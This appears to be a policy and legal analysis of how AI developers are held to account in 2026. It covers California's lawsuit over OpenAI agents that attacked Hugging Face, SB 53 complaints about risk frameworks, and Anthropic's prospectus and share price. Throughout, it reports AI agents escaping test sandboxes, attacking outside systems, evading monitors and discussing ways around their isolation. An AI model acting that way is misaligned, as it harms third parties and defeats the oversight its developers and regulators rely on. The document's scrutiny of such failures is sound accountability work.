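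Investors do not seem to have withdrawn either. In June, before the attack, OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering that could value it at nearly $1 trillion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) that in late September the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors had not yet agreed to that valuation.

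The attack may still have cost OpenAI money, because revenue can rise after a scandal and be lower than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and demand for a much stronger model could easily hide the loss of some wary customers. Some investors may even have taken the attack as evidence of how capable OpenAI's models were. There is no share price reaction to examine, because OpenAI had no listed shares in July. A list of customers who cancelled, with their reasons, would be a good substitute, but nobody outside the company has one.

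Experience in the older industries also suggests that customers will penalise a company only slightly when it harms outsiders. OpenAI emphasised that the incident had not affected its customers' data or the products they used. The victims were Hugging Face and other third parties. Even Hugging Face stayed on good terms with OpenAI in public. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and Hugging Face joined a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models that are capable of hacking.

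State officials reacted much more strongly. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, demanding transparency and arguing that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Three weeks later, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena over what he called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California opened its own investigation in September.

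Alabama also wanted to know which OpenAI employees had raised safety concerns, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports. The names could help establish what the company knew in May and June. But employees who expect prosecutors to receive their names may hesitate to put concerns in writing.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the attacks. California had some financial reason not to sue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that venture capital in the industry, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

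The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it robustly monitored its models throughout development and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to prevent them from breaking out and causing damage. He writes that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

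Bonta's description of what OpenAI promised is stronger than the company's own words in December 2025. Its phrase "egress controls, and monitoring" does not mean constant oversight of every test. OpenAI could argue that it had such controls and monitored the work it thought most dangerous. The state could answer that an ordinary reader would have taken the statement to cover experiments with models whose safeguards were off, where protection mattered most. The state's case on this point will be much stronger if it can produce earlier statements as definite as "highly isolated".

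The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing exposes anyone with a computer on the internet to attack, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such tests. The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said about its tests, so a court could rule against the company without finding any of its safety claims false.

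Bonta also reveals that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI gave the number to an office that can subpoena the company, which suggests that a legal demand can extract information that reputation alone does not.

The number is easy to misread. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint turned this into at least 80 "cyber incidents". IBTimes UK more carefully notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page might count as a loss of control, and so might the attack by 700 agents. Without a definition and a description of each case, outsiders can't tell how many were serious. They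 also can't tell from the number how common such failures are, since OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July alone.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding that information. He alleges that the company refused to describe the full set of incidents and answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also accuses it of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. If that is true, OpenAI discouraged warnings from the only people who could have checked its assurances before the attack.

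California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, return money it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants and leaves room for up to 100 more.

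The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI would earn in about five minutes at $40 billion a year. If the court instead counted each person a statement misled, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. A court order controlling how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, because it would affect how quickly the company can work.

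OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had found. He pointed to the company's published reports, strengthened safeguards and new disclosure rules, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. His complaint about fairness is reasonable, given what Anthropic and Meta had admitted. But other companies' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own tests accurately, and Pusateri does not address that in the reply quoted by NPR and the Associated Press.

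Bonta's office makes its allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on any of them. The suit is separate from the Midas Project's February claim, reported by Fortune (2026), that OpenAI had violated Senate Bill 53 by breaking its own safety framework.

On 1 June, before the agents attacked anyone, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). It concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, who can at least compare what OpenAI told them with how the chatbot behaved. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, and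 the Associated Press mentioned no judgment in any of those cases.

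## Complaints that OpenAI broke its own published framework

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks California law. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these frameworks, has accused OpenAI of doing so with several models. It had no access to OpenAI's logs or unreleased models, and made its case mostly by comparing OpenAI's public documents with each other.

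### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its strictest duties apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it
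- publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification
- summarise, by the time it releases a new frontier model, the risk assessments it carried out under the framework and their results (a system card can include this)
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

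The ban on misleading statements has an exception for those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement could still break the law. The Act has no similar exception for a company that fails to follow its framework.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

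The Act requires a framework to cover certain subjects, such as danger thresholds and outside assessment, but doesn't specify how strict it must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considers this a low bar. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), he says the requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then keep to it and be honest about it.

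### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

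On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a High model. OpenAI did have safeguards against misuse by customers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

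The Midas Project's complaint was about a different danger, that the model itself might act against its developer's wishes. Nolan reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

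OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its intention in the system card. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

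OpenAI's reading makes sense as a policy, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. The Midas Project's reading is closer to the requirement as Nolan describes it, where the cybersecurity rating alone triggers the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the condition to its framework before the release and publishing a justification, as the Act allows, but it instead explained the condition in the card for the first model it affected.

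The ambiguity might not excuse OpenAI even if it acted in good faith. If a court decided that the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI would have failed to comply with it, and the good-faith exception does not cover failures to comply. The ambiguity could still help OpenAI persuade the court to accept its reading or impose a smaller penalty.

OpenAI's reading still requires a judgment about whether the model had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but did not take the same precaution with autonomy. The indirect tests may have justified treating the two differently, but outsiders would need to know much more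 about those tests to judge.

### The missing risk levels

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation (such as interfering in elections) and loss of control over a model. For most of these risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger.

In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published these tiers for any major model released since then, naming the GPT-5.6 preview from June, GPT-5.6 from July and GPT-6 Astra from September. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, gives both sides. The Midas Project said the system cards had neither the tiers nor sections matching the four kinds of risk. OpenAI said it complied with the law and published its results in its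 system cards and frameworks. It said it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how those practices fit the regulations.

But OpenAI states in the newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. It says the Preparedness Framework covers, among other things, practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". An additional policy does not replace the one OpenAI chose to meet the law, so the appeal to the Preparedness Framework is the weakest part of OpenAI's reply.

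OpenAI has a better defence in the details of the newer framework, where the four kinds of risk differ:

| Risk | Tiers in the newer framework | Strength of the complaint about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Three | Weak in substance, because OpenAI published a similar rating under another name |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Three, mainly for biological and chemical threats | Moderate, because OpenAI had a tier it could report |
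| Harmful manipulation | None described | Weak, because there was no tier to report |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly labelled "exploratory" | Strongest, because the older framework reportedly has no separate rating |

A model is in Tier 3 for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level in very similar terms in its safety overview for Astra, and said that Astra had reached it. A reader could reasonably infer that Astra belonged in Tier 3, although OpenAI warns that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

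Readers can't make such an inference about loss of control. According to Capital, Astra's card discusses people's ability to control the model and describes a system that monitors it for misaligned behaviour in real time. But the Midas Project says readers can't tell whether these precautions are the ones Astra's tier requires, because OpenAI did not publish the tier. The omission mattered more after the attack on Hugging Face. In early September, researchers also revealed that thousands of OpenAI's agents had posted about 18,000 messages on an old German wiki, some about ways to get around their isolated test environments.

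OpenAI's wording leaves it some flexibility. It uses the tiers to estimate risk "where appropriate and practicable", and it warns that most of the loss-of-control tiers may change substantially. The passages that define the tiers describe how OpenAI assesses models and do not mention publishing the result.

The Act gives the Midas Project a stronger argument for publishing the tiers. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it did this for Astra, the tiers were arguably among the results that the Act required it to summarise. If it did not, it may have broken its own framework. OpenAI could answer that the Act requires only a summary, and that its Preparedness Framework ratings provide one. That answer is persuasive for hacking but much less so for loss of control.

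The three releases might not count as three violations. The reporting duty applies to each new or substantially modified model that a company gives others to use, unless it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI might argue that the GPT-5.6 preview was such a test, much as Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" in 2025, or that the July release was essentially the same model.

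### What a watchdog can check

Anyone can search a system card for a promised risk tier. A watchdog can also use the public documents to check whether a company published a report by the model's release date and whether it justified a framework change in time. If a company removes sensitive information from a published document, the Act generally requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, so a watchdog can check for that too.

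A watchdog can't use the same documents to check whether an assessment was sound. OpenAI writes that it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and outsiders don't have all that evidence. On 9 September OpenAI added a useful warning to Astra's card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", but readers still had no way to measure the model's reliability.

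The July attack led to a dispute of this kind. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that experts thought the models involved may have reached a risk category that required OpenAI, under its own policies, to pause their development. Whether the experts were right depended on the abilities of a model that outsiders could not test.

OpenAI could answer most of the September complaint by adding a few lines to its system cards, without running new tests. Those lines would still be useful because they would give outsiders a specific claim to challenge. A model in Tier 2 for loss of control can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. If OpenAI put a model in Tier 1 and its agents then repeatedly evaded monitors, outsiders could dispute the Tier 1 rating.

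Employees can see evidence that a watchdog cannot. The Act protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report their company to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will learn little from them directly. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

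### Does the law reward vague promises?

A company that is legally bound by its own promises has a reason to word them vaguely, so that they are hard to break. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that scores above 20% on a test of hacking ability, and another promises to release models only when the risk is "acceptable". If both release a model that scores 25%, the first has clearly broken its promise, while the second can say that it found the risk acceptable. The Act would expose the first company to a penalty even if the two models were equally dangerous.

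Companies had reason to prefer vague wording before the Act, because breaking a promise is embarrassing even without a fine. But xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with a general statement in June 2026, when the Act was already in force. xAI did not explain the change, so it is unclear whether the law influenced it.

A company can also divide its promises between two documents. OpenAI named the newer framework as its framework under California law, so promises found only in the Preparedness Framework may no longer be binding under the Act. If so, the safeguards at issue in the February dispute could now be voluntary. OpenAI would still be liable for misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appeared in.

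One reply to the objection is that anyone can spot vague wording in a published framework and mark it down. Researchers already do something similar. Zhu cites a study by Stelling and colleagues that scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and a rubric that Alaga and colleagues proposed for grading them. A grader could easily give "where appropriate and practicable" a lower mark than "always". The Act also makes it harder for a company to weaken a precise promise unnoticed, because the company must publish the new version and justify any material modification. But Zhu points out that the Act does not define "material modification".

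The reply works for hedges that readers can see, but the February dispute was about a condition they had not noticed. Calvin thought the documents were clear, and OpenAI called the wording ambiguous after releasing the model. A grader who read the promise as Calvin did would have given it a high mark. Graders could reduce this problem by asking each company in advance how it would apply its promises to particular cases, such as a model rated High for hacking but with little autonomy.

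A low grade also has to have consequences for the company. Buyers could demand clearer promises, but the record of earlier public grades gives little reason to expect they will. The legislature could instead set minimum requirements, so a company could not escape a duty by wording it loosely. In August, OpenAI itself called for California's rules to go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

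### Enforcement so far

Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53. After the first, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI for the penalty, but it can publish its findings and try to persuade the attorney general to act. So far, OpenAI has answered both complaints by defending its own reading.

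California's November lawsuit against OpenAI does not openly rely on SB 53. The complaint's caption instead cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the Midas Project's accusation. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and SB 53's duties apply alongside those in other laws.

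The state had practical reasons to build its case on the older law. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty when a company breaks its framework, while the older law also lets the state ask the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. The state can also use the older law to challenge misleading statements about ordinary hacking, without showing that they concerned a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

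## Anthropic's safety reputation before customers and investors

Anthropic is the AI developer most likely to have a trust premium to lose because, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it courts business customers by emphasising safety. In 2026 it fell out with the American government over how the military could use its models, multiplied its revenue and sold shares to the public. These events give some evidence of what a reputation for safety is worth and whether it makes a company's statements more accurate.

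### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US military wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. President Trump responded in February by announcing that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Nolan. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to national security.

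The dispute was unresolved when Anthropic published its prospectus in October. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Outsiders had good reason to believe that Anthropic meant what it said about surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon had wanted the opposite, and by punishing the company it confirmed that the refusal was real. A company that only wanted to look principled could have published a statement of values and signed the contract anyway. But the refusal would be less convincing if Anthropic had expected the dispute to win it more business than it lost, because refusing would then have been good marketing whatever its executives believed.

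The refusal is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's technical claims are accurate. A company can sincerely oppose autonomous weapons and still run a poor test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons. An accurate risk assessment depends on good measurements and a willingness to publish unfavorable results, rather than on the resolve needed to turn down a contract. At most, the dispute is evidence about the company's motives, which matter when readers have to take a claim on trust.

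Direct tests are better evidence about safeguards. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported the results of asking ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. According to The New Republic, Claude was one of two that consistently refused and the only one that tried to dissuade the would-be attackers. Others could repeat that test with ordinary access, but it doesn't show how dangerous Anthropic's models would be without their safeguards.

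### What customers seem to pay for

Customers did not desert Anthropic after the dispute. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter, according to Martin Cid Magazine, and $16.96 billion in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter, the first full one after Trump's order.

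These figures don't measure how many customers came because of the refusal, or how many stayed away. Martin Cid Magazine attributes much of the growth to businesses and developers who use Claude for programming. Two corporate customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of revenue, and companies of that size can test a model on their own work. A rise in app downloads would be weak evidence too, since many people use Claude without paying. Their goodwill may still lead to sales later. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's description of individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because some of them persuade their employers to buy Claude.

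The third quarter is a rough test of how much customers care about safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so buyers who cared a lot about safety might have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Instead, Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 140% to 47%. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, writes that the company struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others. He blames its models, since users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

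This is an imperfect test because Anthropic admitted on 30 July to break-ins by its own models, which gave safety-minded buyers less reason to prefer it. Growth of 47% in three months is also extraordinary for a company of that size, and Astra only went on sale in September.

OpenAI later had a similar setback. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below its target and barely higher than two months earlier. The Wall Street Journal blamed the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2, according to the German investors' site Aktiencheck in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The November figure makes the nearly $70 billion that Axios reported in September even more doubtful.

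Both episodes suggest that buyers react quickly to how well a model works. Safety may still affect which suppliers they consider. A bank could rule out every developer it distrusts and then choose the best model from the rest. No one could tell from the chosen developer's revenue which step had mattered more.

A reputation for safety can also earn money indirectly by attracting staff. The researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic because of its safety reputation, according to the newsletter The State of AI, but resigned in September of the same year over the dangers of AI. He told the Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead. He penalised the company by leaving and criticising it in public.

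### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. The section takes up 93 pages, compared with 38 for the equivalent section in SpaceX's filing.

Much of it concerns reputation. Anthropic warns that it may develop models faster than it can put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and "reputational harm". It also warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". So the company told investors that either problem could cost it money.

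Anthropic could also suffer for other companies' mistakes. Boston 25 News quotes its warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry". This shared reputation gives Anthropic a financial interest in its rivals' safety. But Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that other companies will adopt similar practices, or that its own measures will succeed, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that draws on Politico's reporting.

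Anthropic also lists its outspokenness as a risk, though the penalty would come from politicians rather than customers. Newsbeast reports that the company thinks its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and visa problems for its employees.

The company has described some of the same dangers differently elsewhere:

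| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | "Concerns have been raised" that AI could pose existential risks | Amodei, the chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% |
| Misaligned models | Highly autonomous systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention" | The system card for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" |
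| Safeguards | "Incomplete", and people have got round them before | A spokesperson said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" |

The prospectus wording comes from ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), and Amodei's estimate comes from Nolan. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the spokesperson was responding to Coxon's criticism.

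None of these statements strictly contradicts another. The system card assesses particular models, while the prospectus also covers future ones and lists possible outcomes without giving their likelihood. Safeguards can be among the best in the industry and still be incomplete. But a reader who saw only the card would probably be less worried than one who saw only the prospectus. The August risk report's case that risk is "low" relies partly on the models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so the warning to investors that models are getting better at hiding their objectives could weaken that case.

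The prospectus is milder about extinction than Amodei's writing. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of nearly 20,000 words on the dangers of powerful AI. The Irish Times (2026) quotes his view that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk in the prospectus only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible, and that it plays down both the danger and how much it would sacrifice for safety.

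Anthropic was blunter with investors about its safeguards and more reserved about extinction. The law may help explain the difference, since an investor who lost money could prove that someone had got round the safeguards but could hardly prove that the company had understated the chance of extinction.

### How a prospectus differs from a blog post

The State of AI argues that Anthropic had unusually little to lose by talking about existential risk. Such talk set the company apart from its rivals, and nobody could claim damages if a warning was badly judged. Investors can, however, sue over a prospectus.

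Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement, of which the prospectus is the main part, misstated a material fact or misled them by leaving one out. They do not have to prove that the company knew of the error, and an honest mistake is no defence for the company itself.

Under Section 11, investors can claim roughly the difference between the offer price and what the shares are worth when they sue. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If the price fell to $60 because a hidden safety failure became public, the loss would be $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else had caused part of the fall. California's SB 53, by comparison, limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. But while the shares trade well above $83, investors have little or nothing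 to claim under Section 11, even if a statement in the prospectus was false.

System cards and blog posts are not part of the registration statement. Now that the shares trade, investors could still sue over a false statement in one of them under SEC Rule 10b-5. They would have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, which is much harder without its internal records.

In either kind of case, the statement must be material. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) it added that, for events that may never happen, courts should weigh how likely the event is against how large it would be. A 1% chance of an accident that would wipe out a $1.5 trillion company is an expected loss of $15 billion,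 so even an unlikely disaster can be material. But evidence that a model could help someone kill strangers is material only if investors would care about it, perhaps because they expected lawsuits, a ban or lost sales.

Warnings protect a company because investors can't easily claim it misled them about a danger it had described. Companies therefore have a reason to list every danger they can think of, which makes each warning less informative. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks before they go public.

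A warning protects a company less if the danger has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for leaving its warnings about data security unchanged after it had found a bug that exposed users' data. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had this problem in mind. ABC News quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". If Anthropic included the words "have been" because of the threat of a lawsuit, that threat made the statement more accurate.

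Securities law, like SB 53, makes precise claims much riskier for a company than vague ones. Courts often dismiss claims like "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" as puffery, praise too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Judgements such as "low" also get some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, though a company can mislead investors by omitting important facts about the basis for the opinion.

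Honest warnings can create legal risks too. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's caution that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Moran reports that advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A company's own warnings are useful evidence that it knew of the danger, so a warning that protects Anthropic in shareholder lawsuits might help other plaintiffs.

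### What the SEC has enforced

The SEC has so far pursued much cruder falsehoods. It brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026):

- **Cryptoaiml** allegedly advertised trading signals generated by AI with 98% accuracy, but had no genuine trading platform and made no trades.
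- **TSAI Pro** allegedly promised guaranteed profits to people who rented its AI trading bots, which did not exist.
- **GenesisAI** allegedly deceived investors about a marketplace for AI models, including by inventing a waiting list of customers. The company and its former chief executive settled, and he agreed to pay a civil penalty of $50,000 and to return another $50,000 plus interest.

All three cases concern products or customers that allegedly did not exist, not a working model whose developer overstated its safety. They give little idea of how the SEC would treat a system card, because an investigator can establish that a trading bot doesn't exist without judging whether a risk is "low".

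Shareholders may challenge such claims before the SEC does. Legal 500 reports that the number of AI-related class actions they file has risen each year, and that the trend continued in 2026. These suits often concern risk disclosures and statements about what a company's technology can do. A suit over safety claims could force a developer to hand over its test records, which customers can't do by threatening to leave.

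### How the shares reacted to safety news

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. That day Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The table gives the share price on that day and on two others with important safety news:

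| Date | Share price | Safety news | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Closed just over $97, 17% above the offer price | Amodei's promise; a protest at the company's headquarters | First day of trading |
| 24 November | Fell 6.6%, and below the $83 offer price for the first time | Axios reports that staff fear unreleased models | Sell-off in AI shares |
| 30 November | Rose about 16% to $106.45 | Anthropic delays training its next model | A major share index adds Anthropic |

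There is only weak evidence that the fall on 24 November was a penalty for the Axios report. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026) says the shares had fallen every day since their debut, and attributes the latest drop to a wider sell-off in AI companies. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.4% that day, about five percentage points less than Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions the high valuation, the cost of data centres and the possibility of more sales by insiders, but not safety. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found the cause unclear.

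On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

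Other explanations for the rise in the share price are at least as plausible as the obvious one, that investors now reward caution. At the close of trading that day, the MSCI Global Standard Index added Anthropic, which obliged funds that follow the index to buy the shares. That may explain much of the rise after the opening. Aktiencheck's *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) mentions the view that a cautious company will fare better with regulators, but warns that outsiders cannot tell which factor mattered most. Nolan also reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them and some experts doubted them, but investors who believed them might have bought the shares because the models seemed more powerful.

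Investors also couldn't confirm that the company had waited six weeks, because outsiders can't see when it would otherwise have started training the model. There is reason to believe the announcement, since employees can check it and a false statement to shareholders would be legally risky, but a higher share price isn't evidence that the delay happened.

By 3 December the shares had closed at a record $121.04. Two weeks of trading can't establish how investors respond to safety news, especially for a new share that often moves by several percent within hours. The studies of fraud and pollution in older industries covered many cases of established misconduct. Nothing in those two weeks showed that Anthropic had made a false safety claim, so the penalty for one remains unmeasured.

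### What shareholders add as an audience

Because of Anthropic's listing, investors with money at stake and a right to sue now read what the company says. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told the Associated Press that American rules require companies to disclose their risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. The prospectus partly supports him, because it gathered into one legally binding document many admissions that the public would otherwise have had to look for in separate places.

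Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out its risks to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with Oxfam. In the prospectus, Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of skills that can follow.

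The objection is strongest for the worst outcomes. Mowshowitz jokes that if Anthropic's AI kills everyone, its shares and bonds will perform identically. Investors, like customers, can't escape that danger by switching, so it hardly affects which asset they buy. Shareholders have more reason to care about a limited disaster that would bring lawsuits or a ban. They may press the company to prevent it, or to keep the risk quiet if they hope to sell before it happens.

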